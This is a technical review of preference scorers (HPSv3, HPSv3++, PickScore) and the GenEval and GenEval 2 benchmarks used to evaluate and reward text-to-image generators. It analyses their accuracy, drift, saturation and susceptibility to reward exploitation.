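HPSv3 is built on Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, instead of CLIP or BLIP. Ma and colleagues added a small network that turns the model's features into a score, and trained all the weights. The training set had 1.52 million pairs: 652,000 from the new annotation, 250,000 from HPDv2, 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from ImageReward's data and 150,000 from Midjourney. The researchers shrank every picture to about 448 pixels a side. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels loses about four-fifths of its pixels, so HPSv3 may miss small faults that a person would notice at full size.

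The loss is a variant of Bradley–Terry. The standard version treats each score as exact, so it penalises the model heavily for a confident verdict that the annotators contradict, even if the annotators were wrong. HPSv3 predicts two numbers for each picture, a mean score μ and an uncertainty σ, and treats the true score as a draw from a Gaussian distribution with those values:

```
P(people prefer A to B) = average of 1 / (1 + exp( −(r_A − r_B) ))
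                          over r_A ~ N(μ_A, σ_A) and r_B ~ N(μ_B, σ_B)
```

Suppose A's mean is 2 higher than B's. If both standard deviations (σ) are zero, the formula gives the usual 88% chance that people prefer A. If both are 2, the chance drops to about 73%. If the annotators chose B, the loss is about 2.1 in the first case and 1.3 in the second, so the model can reduce the loss from a doubtful label by predicting a large σ.

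A large σ may not accompany every picture outside the range where HPSv3 is reliable. The same network predicts μ and σ, and it learned both from the same pairs. Nothing in the loss makes σ large for pictures unlike any in the training set.

### Accuracy on four test sets

Ma and colleagues tested how often each scorer picks the image that people preferred. All figures are percentages.

| Scorer | HPDv3 test | HPDv2 test | Pick-a-Pic test | ImageReward test |
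|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| MPS | 64.3 | 83.5 | 63.1 | 67.5 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |

HPSv3 leads on three of the four tests, but by very different margins. On HPDv3 it beats PickScore by 11.3 percentage points, which Ma and colleagues report as 17.2%, the relative increase from 65.6 to 76.9. On Pick-a-Pic it beats PickScore by only 2.3 points. On ImageReward's test it beats ImageReward by 1.7 points but scores below MPS, a CLIP-based scorer from 2024. Su and colleagues also report 66.8% for HPSv3 and 65.1% for ImageReward on that test, but their figures for the older scorers match this table to the decimal, so the results may not be a separate measurement. Gaps of a point or so mean little, because PickScore gets 61.6% on ImageReward's test here and 62.8%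 in the comparison described in the previous section.

The small lead on ImageReward's test probably has more to do with the test than with HPSv3. ImageReward's annotators agreed only 65.3% of the time, and there seems to be little left to predict in their votes. When Ma and colleagues trained their seven-billion-parameter model on ImageReward's data alone, it reached 65.5%, hardly better than the much smaller original ImageReward model.

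HPDv3 has more room for improvement, and the older scorers do badly on it. ImageReward scores 58.6%, below the 59.9% of an aesthetic predictor that doesn't use the prompt. This is fairly good evidence that a scorer trained on 2022 pictures loses accuracy on later ones, although the photographs and the different annotators could also contribute to the low score.

Fixing this apparently took both more varied data and a larger model. CLIP, trained under the same conditions as HPSv3, scored 63.5% on HPDv3, lower than PickScore, which was trained without any HPDv3 data. The larger model scored 66.6% when trained on HPDv2 alone. Combining the larger model with the more varied data raised the score to 76.9%. The uncertainty term in the loss added 0.6 points on HPDv3 and 2.2 on Pick-a-Pic.

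HPSv3's training mixture includes pairs from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and HPDv2, so all four test sets resemble something in it. The results therefore show that HPSv3 works inside its widened range, but they are much weaker evidence of where that range ends. Measuring accuracy separately on images from CogView4 and PixArt-Σ, which appear only in the test portion, would be more informative about that limit.

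Ma and colleagues also checked whether HPSv3's average scores put generators in the same order as people do. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.94, against 0.87 for HPSv2, 0.81 for PickScore and 0.77 for ImageReward. Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.82, which means HPSv3 put about one pair of generators in eleven in the wrong order. Ranking generators is easier than ranking two pictures, because errors on single pictures largely cancel when each generator's average covers thousands of them. The top generators are still hard to separate. Kolors averaged 10.55, FLUX.1-dev 10.43, and Playground v2.5 and Infinity about 10.3, while Stable Diffusion 2 averaged −0.24. The 0.12 gap between Kolors and FLUX.1-dev corresponds to a preference of at most 53 to 47 under the Bradley–Terry formula.

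HPSv3 also did well at choosing pictures. Ma and colleagues built a procedure that picks the best of four generators for a prompt, generates a batch of pictures, then adds noise to the highest-scoring one and starts the next batch from it. They ran this with different scorers and asked people to compare the results on 100 prompts. People preferred the HPSv3 version to the ImageReward version 87% of the time. The PickScore version tended towards garish colours. But the procedure never changed the generators' weights, so it put far less optimization pressure on the scorer than reinforcement learning does.

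### The challenge from HPSv3++

*HPSv3++* (2026) argues that HPSv3 is already outdated for two reasons. First, HPSv3 misorders pictures from generators of different strength, sometimes scoring a poor or off-topic picture above a better one. The paper illustrates this with a row of example pictures, which show that such errors happen but not how often. Second, HPSv3 becomes less able to tell pictures apart while a generator trains on it. The standard deviation of its scores within a group of pictures falls from 1.07 to 0.82 over a training run.

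HPSv3++ began by collecting new votes on images made from about 185,000 English and Chinese prompts, with extra weight on sports, human activity and pictures containing text. Qwen-Image, a strong generator absent from HPDv3, made six images for each prompt. Annotators picked the best and worst of the six, once for how well they followed the prompt and once for visual quality. The resulting dataset, HPDv3++, has about 212,000 comparisons, 95,000 on prompt following and 117,000 on visual quality. Each pair comes from a single generator, so these comparisons resemble the ones in GRPO much more closely than HPDv3's do, although pairing only the best with the worst still leaves out the images that are hardest to rank.

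Before using the labels, the developers checked them with HPSv3 itself and with Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. They discarded an image pair only if both models disagreed with the annotators. The rule is cautious, but if HPSv3 misjudges some newer images and Qwen3-VL makes some of the same mistakes, the rule removes the labels that would have corrected them.

The filtering also makes HPSv3's accuracy on the new test hard to interpret, because every pair the two programs removed was one that HPSv3 had got wrong. HPSv3 is right on roughly 75% of the remaining visual-quality pairs and 73% of the prompt-following pairs, close to its 76.9% on HPDv3, but these scores overstate how well it copes with an unfamiliar generator. Cleaning cut the visual-quality pairs from about 164,000 to 117,000 and the prompt-following pairs from 145,000 to 95,000. If this check accounted for all of the cuts, HPSv3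 agreed with only about 53% of the original visual-quality votes and 48% of the prompt-following votes, about what guessing would achieve. The developers also removed duplicates and faulty prompts, so the true figures are probably higher, but we can't tell how much higher from the filtered test.

Another result suggests that the filter inflated HPSv3's scores. The developers rebuilt HPSv3 on a newer base, the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. The rebuilt version did slightly better on HPDv3 (77.6%) but got 67.2% and 67.4% on the two new tests, where the original got 74.5% and 73.3%. Some of the original's six- or seven-point advantage may come from its use in choosing the labels, since the rebuilt version wasn't used for that.

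### Learning from new votes without losing the old ones

Training a network on new data often damages what it learned before. The first stage of HPSv3++ deals with this by changing the direction of each update. At every step the developers compute two gradients, g_new from a batch of new comparisons and g_ref from a batch of HPDv3 comparisons. If the two point in broadly compatible directions, they use g_new as it is. Otherwise they remove the part that conflicts:

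```
if g_new · g_ref ≤ 0:
    g_new  ←  g_new − ( g_new · g_ref / ‖g_ref‖² ) · g_ref
```

Suppose the network had only two weights, with g_ref = (1, 0) and g_new = (−1, 2). Their dot product is −1, so they conflict. The correction changes g_new to (0, 2), which removes the change to the first weight and keeps the change to the second. For a small step, this leaves the loss on the old batch almost unchanged, but there is no such guarantee for comparisons outside HPDv3.

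This training, which started from the rebuilt HPSv3, worked roughly as intended. Accuracy on the new tests rose from 67.2% to 74.7% for visual quality and from 67.4% to 79.8% for prompt-following, while accuracy on HPDv3 fell slightly, from 77.6% to 76.5%. The training took only about two hours on eight GPUs, so collecting the votes was surely the more expensive part.

The second stage adds two inputs to the score. The first is the generator's strength, which a small extra network (the Capability Encoder) estimates from the pictures. The second is the generator's training progress, which the user supplies as a number from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Both inputs rescale and shift the features inside the part of the network that produces the score, so the same picture can get different scores at different points in a training run.

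For this stage the developers reused the visual-quality votes and added about 54,000 groups of pictures without votes. Some came from generators of different strength (Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and Qwen-Image). Others came from successive checkpoints of Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1-dev during training on the first-stage reward. On these groups, the loss encourages HPSv3++ to spread its scores further apart, especially for stronger generators and later checkpoints. Another term trains it to rank pictures from different generators.

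### A wider spread is not a better ranking

The developers treat a wide spread of scores within a group as a sign that the scorer is familiar with that kind of picture. The original HPSv3 had a spread of 2.79 on Qwen-Image, whose images were not in its training data, and 3.53 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was familiar. After the first stage, which added coverage of Qwen-Image, the spread there doubled to 5.63, while the spread on Stable Diffusion 1.5 barely moved, to 3.65. That fits their interpretation, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 may produce a wider mix of good and bad pictures, which would also explain the original gap.

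They also tried changing the spread of the scores directly. Training the scorer to squeeze its scores together lowered accuracy on HPDv3 from 77.3% to 75.5%. Accuracy barely changed when they trained it to push the scores apart, staying at about 77.5% for 3,000 steps.

Doubling every score doubles the spread but doesn't change the order of the pictures. It also doesn't change training under standard GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. A drop in the spread from 1.07 to 0.82 would therefore not by itself weaken the training signal.

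Dividing by a small spread amplifies noise, as the first section explained. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this "illusory advantage". *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) argues that the division makes the advantage a biased estimate, and suggests dropping prompts whose pictures all score alike or adjusting the division. Without the division, a scorer with widely separated scores would push the generator harder, including in the wrong direction wherever its ranking was wrong.

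The spread of HPSv3's scores may also have fallen because the generator's pictures became more alike, which *HPSv3++* notes tends to happen during this kind of training. Similar pictures should get similar scores. To show that HPSv3 could no longer detect real differences, someone would need to have people vote on pairs from late in the run and then check HPSv3's accuracy on those pairs.

The rising spread of HPSv3++ scores is mostly by design. In a test on a fixed set of pictures, changing only the scorer's training-progress input, t, from 0 to 1 raised the average spread from 0.72 to 1.05 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 1.24 to 1.60 for Stable Diffusion XL and from 0.99 to 1.21 for Qwen-Image. Because the pictures didn't change, the extra spread can't come from the scorer detecting anything new in them. The loss sets a target spread of 1 + 0.4t times the first-stage value. At t = 1 the target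 ratio is 1.4, and the measured ratio was about 1.4 for Stable Diffusion XL and Qwen-Image.

### Where the gain to 86.7% comes from

HPSv3++ gets 86.7% accuracy on HPDv3's test, 9.8 points above HPSv3's 76.9%, and this result doesn't depend on spread. All of the gain came in the second stage, since accuracy after the first was 76.5%.

One possible explanation is that HPSv3 learned to recognise good generators. HPDv3's annotated pairs usually compare pictures from two different generators, and the second stage trains the scorer to rank pictures across generators without human votes on them. A scorer that rated pictures higher for looking like a strong generator's output would often be right on this test, because people usually prefer the stronger generator's picture. This would not help in GRPO, where all the pictures in a group come from the same generator.

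Two results suggest that this is not the full explanation. When the developers first trained the Capability Encoder to identify the source generator and then froze it, accuracy on HPDv3 reached only 77.8%. The full version also improved on pairs in which both images came from Qwen-Image, from 74.7% to 79.1% for visual quality and from 79.8% to 88.1% for prompt-following. More training on visual-quality votes could explain the visual-quality gain. The prompt-following gain is harder to explain because this stage used no prompt-following votes. Both kinds of vote concern the same six images for each prompt, so it would be worth checking whether any prompt-following test pairs also appear among the visual-quality training pairs.

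HPSv3++ has more modest results on other groups' data. On GenAI-Bench, a separate preference benchmark, it scores 76.3%, against 70.8% for HPSv3. It scores 66.0% on ImageReward's test, slightly below HPSv3, and 70.5% on Pick-a-Pic, about two points below. Its higher accuracy on newer images seems to have come with a small loss of accuracy on older ones.

For training, the most important test of a scorer is how it affects a generator that uses its score as the reward. The developers trained each of three generators with Flow-GRPO for 500 steps, once with each scorer and with otherwise matched settings. They then evaluated the generators on GenEval, which neither run used as a reward.

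| Generator | Start | HPSv3: best | HPSv3: step 500 | HPSv3++: best | HPSv3++: step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.947 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.976 | 0.968 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.870 | 0.893 | 0.825 | 0.908 | 0.903 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.869 | 0.871 | 0.803 | 0.873 | 0.831 |

FLUX.1-dev provides the clearest evidence in favor of HPSv3++. When the model was trained with HPSv3, its GenEval score rose until step 200 and then fell well below where it started. With HPSv3++, the score was still near its peak at step 500. Stable Diffusion XL got worse with both, though less with HPSv3++. On Qwen-Image, which generated the images for all the new votes, HPSv3++ was ahead at step 300 and marginally behind by step 500.

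Unlike the GenEval scores, CLIP's measure of how well images match their prompts got worse on two of the generators. For FLUX.1-dev it fell from 0.271 to 0.263 with HPSv3 and to 0.246 with HPSv3++, and Qwen-Image shows the same pattern. CLIP predicts human votes poorly, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat the GenEval gains as proof that prompt-following improved in general.

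Twelve annotators compared Qwen-Image pictures for 100 prompts and preferred the generator trained with HPSv3++ 77.5% of the time. The developers say their fairly aggressive training settings bring out the differences between the two rewards, and that the visual differences are less obvious under milder settings. They also say that generators can still exploit HPSv3++, for instance through subtle structural errors or highly repetitive patterns.

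HPSv3++ is probably a better reward than HPSv3 for the generators it covers, and the new votes seem to be a substantial part of the reason. But those votes concern only one generator, and the HPSv3++ paper acknowledges that the training data may not represent unseen generators or much longer training runs. A new dataset extends the range of images on which the reward is reliable, but later generators can still produce images outside that range.

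### Do preference scores run out on strong generators?

Yu and Lu (2026), in *CAST*, scored 307,772 images from four strong generators: Qwen-Image-2512, FLUX.2-dev, HiDream and ZImage. They used PickScore and GenEval 2, a benchmark in which a vision-language model separately checks each object, count, attribute and position in the prompt. They concluded that preference scores saturate on generators this good and so provide almost no signal for training.

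Their main statistic is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Score | Mean, by generator | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.887 to 0.907 | 0.045 to 0.048 |
| GenEval 2 | 0.734 to 0.829 | 0.177 to 0.225 |

GenEval 2 appears to vary about four times as much as PickScore when measured by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. But this measure only makes sense for a quantity with a meaningful zero. GenEval 2 has one, because a score of 0 means that the checker found nothing the prompt asked for. PickScore doesn't, because its training loss depends only on differences between scores. For example, a PickScore mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.042 give a coefficient of 0.047. Subtracting 0.8 from every score would leave the ranking of the images unchanged, but it would lower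 the mean to 0.10 and raise the coefficient to 0.42, about twice GenEval 2's.

For the same reason, a mean PickScore near 0.9 doesn't show that the score is close to a ceiling. PickScore's training doesn't set 1 as the score for a perfect image. Neither the zero point nor the unit affects GRPO's advantages.

The figures also pool pictures from many prompts, while GRPO compares pictures only within one prompt. Much of GenEval 2's variation could come from some prompts being easier than others, which GRPO cannot use. Yu and Lu's results suggest that this is a concern, because FLUX.2-dev already averages at least 0.95 on 18.8% of GenEval 2's prompts and Qwen-Image-2512 does so on 11.6%. The structured score therefore provides little training signal on those prompts either.

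A second measurement in the same study avoids these problems because it uses only rankings, which wouldn't change if either score were shifted or stretched. Yu and Lu took pairs of images made for the same prompt and checked whether PickScore and GenEval 2 ranked them in the same order. The two scores agreed on only 52.5% to 56.7% of pairs, depending on the generator, when chance would give 50%. This shows that raising PickScore is a poor way to get the right number of objects in the right place.

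PickScore and GenEval 2 measure different things, so they should sometimes disagree even if PickScore still tracks what people like. Someone might reasonably prefer a handsome picture with four monkeys to an ugly one with the requested five. GenEval 2 also adds some noise because it uses the checker's probabilities. Two pictures that both satisfy the prompt will usually get slightly different scores, and their order may be close to random. Votes from people on the same pairs would distinguish these explanations from a failure of PickScore.

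Yu and Lu's training runs suggest that the preference reward still carried a usable signal, but for something other than what GenEval 2 measures. They trained FLUX.2-dev with Flow-GRPO's original preference reward, using 2,048 pictures and 128 updates. Its GenEval 2 score fell from 83.2 to 81.9, while its score on Qwen-Image-Bench, a test of overall quality, rose from 52.8 to 53.3. A reward with no usable signal probably wouldn't have moved the two scores in opposite directions. When they used GenEval 2 as the reward, with the same number of pictures and updates, the GenEval 2 score rose to 84.5 and overall quality stayed at about 52.7. The pattern didn't hold for Qwen-Image-2512, where the preference reward left the GenEval 2 score almost unchanged and slightly lowered overall quality.

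These measurements are for PickScore, whose training images date from 2023 or earlier. HPSv3 was trained on images from stronger generators and might do better on the same four generators. A useful test would measure how accurately it predicts new human votes between images from a single one of these generators, including close calls.

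## GenEval: checking an image with an object detector

Preference models like PickScore and HPSv3 give each picture a single score, which isn't enough to tell whether the picture has four monkeys or five. In *GENEVAL* (2023), Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt proposed a narrower test that gives a reason for each pass or fail. It runs an object detector over the picture and compares the results with the prompt. GenEval began as a benchmark for comparing generators, and researchers later turned it into a training reward.

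### From a prompt to a pass or fail

GenEval has 553 prompts, which come from six templates filled in with random words.

| Task | Example | Prompts | What earns a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | a photo of a bench | 80 | the object is there |
| Two objects | a photo of a book and a laptop | 99 | both objects are there |
| Counting | a photo of three giraffes | 80 | the number is exact |
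| Colour | a photo of a red bicycle | 94 | the object has the right colour |
| Position | a photo of an apple left of a cup | 100 | the objects are in the right relation |
| Attribute binding | a photo of a red apple and a blue cup | 100 | each object has its own colour |

The objects are the 80 categories of COCO, the set of photographs on which most good detectors were trained. Counts range from two to four, positions are left, right, above and below, and there are ten colours. Ghosh and colleagues left out grey because grey objects are hard to tell from black or white ones.

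No template combines a number, a colour and a position, but "two red apples left of a cup" is a convenient prompt for showing all the rules at once:

1. **Detection.** Mask2Former, a network trained on COCO, lists the objects it finds. For each one it gives a category, a confidence between 0 and 1, a bounding box and a mask of the object's pixels. GenEval ignores anything with a confidence below 0.3. If no apple or no cup remains, the picture fails.
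2. **Counting.** The detector tends to report too many objects when a picture has several of the same kind, so the threshold for counting is 0.9. If it finds apples with confidences of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.60, the third doesn't count and the total is two.
3. **Position.** GenEval compares the centres of the boxes and requires a small gap that depends on their widths (w):

```
A is left of B if   x_A < x_B − 0.1 · (w_A + w_B)
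```

The centres of an apple 100 pixels wide and a cup 120 pixels wide must be more than 22 pixels apart. If they are closer, people tend to see the objects as overlapping rather than side by side.

4. **Colour.** GenEval crops the picture to each apple, paints everything outside the mask grey, and uses CLIP to find which of the ten colours best fits the crop.
5. **Verdict.** The picture scores 1 if every check succeeds and 0 otherwise.

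A generator makes four images for each prompt. Its overall score is the average of its six task scores, and changing the random seeds shifts that overall score by 0.01 to 0.02.

GenEval describes the error in each failed picture, such as a missing cup or three apples instead of two. Ghosh and colleagues used these descriptions to find recurring errors in particular generators. IF-XL, a generator from the DeepFloyd group, tended to put the first object in the prompt on the left regardless of the position requested, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 often swapped the colours of two objects. A preference score would be, at best, slightly lower for such pictures.

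### Agreement with people in 2023

Ghosh and colleagues collected five annotations for each of 1,200 pictures. A third of the pictures came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a third from IF-XL, and a third were real images that CLIP had retrieved from the web for the same prompts. GenEval's verdicts matched the annotators' 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed 88% of the time. On the 860 pictures where all five annotators agreed, GenEval's verdicts matched theirs 91% of the time.

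These figures are good, but a much simpler method comes close. CLIP's similarity score, with a pass mark tuned separately for each task, agreed with annotators 80% of the time. GenEval's advantage was larger on tasks that involve structure, with 82% agreement against CLIP's 73% for counting and 82% against 68% for position. CLIP did slightly better on single objects and colours.

Agreement rates also depend on how often generators succeed. Nearly every single-object picture was correct, so a checker that passed everything would have done well on that task. GenEval's Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, was about zero for single objects. For counting it was 0.65, but it would have been 0.37 with the 0.3 confidence threshold. Ghosh and colleagues chose the higher threshold to fit the annotations, but it doesn't seem to be overfitted, because cross-validation gave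 about the same agreement on held-out pictures.

GenEval depends very little on taste compared with a preference model, because someone who dislikes a picture can still agree that it has two apples in it.

### From benchmark to reward

GenEval is attractive as a reward because it needs no human votes once it is running. But a strict pass-or-fail score is a poor training signal for hard prompts. Suppose a generator makes four pictures for "a photo of four giraffes" and they show one, two, three and three giraffes. All four fail and score 0, so GRPO has no differences to learn from.

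Liu and colleagues' counting reward avoids this by giving partial credit. The four pictures score 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75, so their advantages are about −1.5, −0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, and the generator moves towards drawing more giraffes. For prompts about colour or position, a picture earns part of the reward if it has the right number of objects and the rest if the colour or position is also right.

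Some rules that hardly matter in a benchmark could matter a lot in training. For every task except counting, the official checker sets no upper limit on the number of objects. Three books and two laptops pass as "a book and a laptop", so a generator trained directly on the checker's result could learn to draw extra copies to improve its chance of passing. When a prompt asks for four giraffes, a half-formed fifth doesn't affect the result if the detector's confidence in it stays below 0.9. Training selects for images that just pass these thresholds, whereas nothing pushes an ordinary generator toward them.

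The check also ignores everything except the requested objects, and a dog with two faces still counts as a dog. *DynEval* (2026), which proposes scoring image quality together with the match to the prompt, reports that GenEval often gives high scores to distorted pictures that people rate low.

### Pictures outside the detector's range

Ghosh and colleagues identified several cases in which the detector goes wrong. It was trained mostly on photographs and does poorly on pictures that look very different, such as clip art. When objects of the same kind overlap, it may merge them into one box. If an object has holes, the mask may include the background visible through them, and CLIP may then assign the wrong colour.

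The list of categories is a harder limit. COCO has a category for people but none for fingers, so GenEval can check that a picture contains three people but not that each hand has five fingers. Malformed body parts were by far the most common fault in ImageReward's annotations, and no GenEval prompt tests for them. The 80 categories also leave out flamingos, violins and mushrooms. A reward based on GenEval therefore covers only a small and slightly arbitrary part of what people ask generators to draw.

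The position rule uses only two-dimensional coordinates, without depth, a problem that better detection wouldn't solve. A suitcase under a table overlaps the table's bounding box, so a correct picture of this arrangement will probably fail.

### Benchmark drift

In *GenEval 2* (2025), Kamath, Chang and colleagues tested whether the 2023 agreement figures still held. They ran GenEval's prompts through eight generators released since 2022 and had three annotators say whether each picture matched its prompt. Six of the generators also received longer, rewritten versions of the prompts, which brought the total to 23,226 annotations. The table gives the percentage of pictures that passed with the original prompts.

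| Generator | GenEval | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

The gap between GenEval's scores and human judgments is large enough to change rankings. People ranked Gemini first, while GenEval ranked it behind Qwen-Image and Bagel. Papers often claim progress based on a gain of two or three points, which is much smaller than GenEval's error for any recent generator.

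Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. They argue that newer generators' pictures look less and less like COCO's photographs, so the detector fails on them more often. Their examples are persuasive. COCO's photographs usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or diners around them. When Bagel drew a perfectly good dining table, the detector labelled it a bench. Bagel also drew a toothbrush above a bus, as requested, and the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird, presumably because objects above buses in photographs tend to be birds.

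But the growing gap doesn't by itself show that the detector has become less accurate. It is a net figure, in which wrong passes cancel wrong failures. If people accept a share h of a generator's pictures, GenEval fails a share m of the correct ones, and it passes a share w of the wrong ones, then:

```
GenEval score = h · (1 − m) + (1 − h) · w
```

If both error rates were always 20%, Stable Diffusion 2.1, with h at 42.5%, would score 45.5%, because the wrong passes would make up for the wrong failures. Gemini, with h at 93.1%, would score 75.9%, because it makes few wrong pictures that GenEval could pass by mistake. These predictions, and those for Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1-dev, are within a point of the actual scores. The other four generators scored three to six points higher than predicted. The 20% error rate is also close to the 17% disagreement that Ghosh and colleagues measured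 in 2023.

The table is therefore consistent with a detector that always misjudged one picture in five, but whose wrong passes and wrong failures stopped cancelling out once generators got good. Ghosh and colleagues' own results also fit this explanation. In 2023 their annotators accepted 72% of IF-XL's pictures and GenEval passed 61%, already an 11-point gap. The human standard isn't fixed either. Annotators accepted 57% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures in the 2023 study and 42.5% in the later one, although the two studies used different pictures and questions. Kamath and colleagues have a label for every picture, so they could calculate both error rates for each generator and determine how much of the gap is drift as they define it.

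Under either explanation, GenEval must have failed at least 19% of Gemini's correct pictures, since the gap is 17.7 points out of 93.1. Training with GRPO on GenEval's score would push a generator away from such pictures and towards equally correct ones that the detector recognises.

### An audit of the failures

A smaller check in *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) supports this. GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that GenEval had marked incorrect and judged 190 of them (84%) correct.

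GenEval's overall error rate can be much lower than 84%. If people would accept 95% of a generator's images, and GenEval misjudges 20% of the acceptable images and 20% of the unacceptable ones, about 83% of the images it fails will be acceptable. The audit result is roughly what we would expect from a strong generator and a mediocre checker.

The auditor was also a model that makes errors, and a human check of even a few dozen images would have helped a lot. The audit covered only images that GenEval had failed, so it can't reveal images that GenEval passed by mistake, and it gives no corrected score. EPIC, which repairs images after generation, had scored below two competing methods on GenEval, so its developers had a motive to look for faults in the benchmark. The competing methods' failures would need the same review before anyone could say whether the ranking should change.

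### Prompts written for the detector

Developers can also make the pictures easier for the detector to handle. Many image generators now first use a language model to expand a short request into a detailed one. *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) gives the instructions that the team's language model follows for GenEval requests. Their stated aim is a prompt that is easy to draw "in a way that GenEval can verify".

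The instructions follow the checker's rules closely. For counting prompts, the language model must arrange the objects in a simple row or grid, with enough space between them that the detector doesn't merge them. For position prompts, it must use a flat, front-facing view in which the centres of the bounding boxes make the relation obvious. Objects must have a uniform colour under neutral light, and the background should be plain and free of anything that resembles another COCO category. The language model also receives the benchmark's record of the required objects, counts and colours, which an ordinary user's request doesn't have. If the prompt differs from this record, the language model must follow the record.

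Lens's GenEval score rose from 0.843 to 0.930 when GPT-5.5 rewrote the prompts, with no change to the generator's weights. Qwen-Image reached 0.926 with the same method, against 0.868 in the report's main comparison. GPT-OSS, a weaker open-weight language model, raised Lens's score only to 0.874, and the smallest rewriter tested lowered it to 0.820.

Some of this gain is surely real. A detailed prompt helps a generator as well as a detector, and rewriting with different instructions also improved Lens's results on tests of written text and general prompts. *Lens* has no experiment that separates better pictures from easier detection, but Kamath and colleagues' annotations allow a rough estimate. Those researchers used rewritten prompts from Bagel's developers, which describe ordinary scenes without mentioning bounding boxes. The changes are in percentage points.

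| Generator | Change in GenEval score | Change according to people |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | +16.7 | +22.2 |
| Bagel | +7.3 | +7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | +6.7 | +3.6 |
| Qwen-Image | +5.8 | +2.4 |

Rewriting fixed real mistakes by the weaker generators, and their GenEval scores, if anything, understated the improvement. For the two best generators, the gain in GenEval score was about twice the real improvement, so much of it came from correct pictures that the detector could now recognise.

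The same reasoning applies even more strongly to the Lens instructions. With Bagel's rewrites, Qwen-Image scored 87.2% on GenEval, and people accepted 94.8% of its pictures, so only about 5% had real errors. The Lens instructions produced a score 5.4 points higher than that 87.2%. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different rewriters and different pictures, but a gain that large probably came partly from objects being easier to detect.

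The detector's count is correct when four giraffes stand well spaced in a row, and the score probably agrees with people better after the rewriting than before. But the rewriting changes what the test measures. A score of 0.930 reflects how well a generator draws catalogue photographs of separate objects, and is little guide to whether it can draw four giraffes crowded around a waterhole. Lens's developers published the instructions and also reported the score without rewriting. Reinforcement learning could plausibly lead a generator to the same plain, well-spaced compositions without any instructions, and readers would then have no document that revealed it.

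### GenEval 2

Kamath and colleagues also concluded that GenEval is saturated. When the prompts were rewritten, people accepted at least 94.8% of the images from each of the four newest generators. Their replacement benchmark has 800 new prompts and a different checker.

The new vocabulary has 40 objects, half of them outside COCO, along with 18 colours, materials and patterns, numbers up to seven, and relations such as "behind" and "chasing". Prompts combine these freely, and each has three to ten "atoms", the separate objects, attributes, counts or relations that the image must show correctly. For example, "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. In December 2025, people judged that the best generator got 85.3% of atoms right, but only 35.8% of whole prompts.

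A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, replaces the detector. The method, Soft-TIFA, puts one question per atom to the model (how many bicycles are there? are the cows plastic?) and records the probability p that it gives to the right answer. Two averages follow:

```
atom-level score   = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N) / N
prompt-level score = (p_1 · p_2 · … · p_N)^(1/N)
```

For one picture of the bicycles and cows, the model gave a probability of 0.99 to five of the right answers and almost zero to the right answers for both counts. The atom-level score was 0.71 and the prompt-level score was 0.01. A single atom with a probability near zero sharply lowers the prompt-level score, much as one failed check makes a picture fail in the original GenEval.

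Kamath and colleagues compared checkers by the chance that each scores a correct picture above an incorrect one. This was 94.5% for Soft-TIFA and 92.4% for VQAScore, which puts the whole prompt into one question. They repeated the test with vision-language models from three dates. VQAScore became less accurate on generators released after the vision-language model it used. This is better evidence of drift than the net gap on GenEval, because wrong passes and wrong failures can't cancel out in this measure. Soft-TIFA was less affected, possibly because short questions about single objects are less sensitive to how the rest of the picture looks. Kamath and colleagues warn that it may also drift, given more time.

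Soft-TIFA scores still differ from human judgments. Gemini's prompt-level score was 44.6% with Soft-TIFA and 31.0% with human annotators, an overestimate nearly as large as the old detector's underestimate. Part of the gap comes from the formula, which gives some credit to pictures that people would mark wrong. On verbs such as "chasing", Soft-TIFA scores were much too low, averaging 31.4% against 65.0% from people. The human labels are also more limited than in the GenEval study, with one annotator per picture and half of the benchmark covered.

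*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) still runs GenEval with the original Mask2Former detector. For GenEval 2, it adds a second vision-language model to check the first.

### Detectors with an open vocabulary

The other response to GenEval's limits is to keep the rules and replace the detector. Mask2Former can only detect the categories it was trained on. An open-vocabulary detector takes a name or short phrase and searches the image for whatever matches it, and an open-vocabulary segmenter does the same but returns the object's exact outline. Ghosh and colleagues expected such detectors, trained on a wider range of images, to remove the restrictions on both categories and art. The change is easy because each part of GenEval can be replaced separately.

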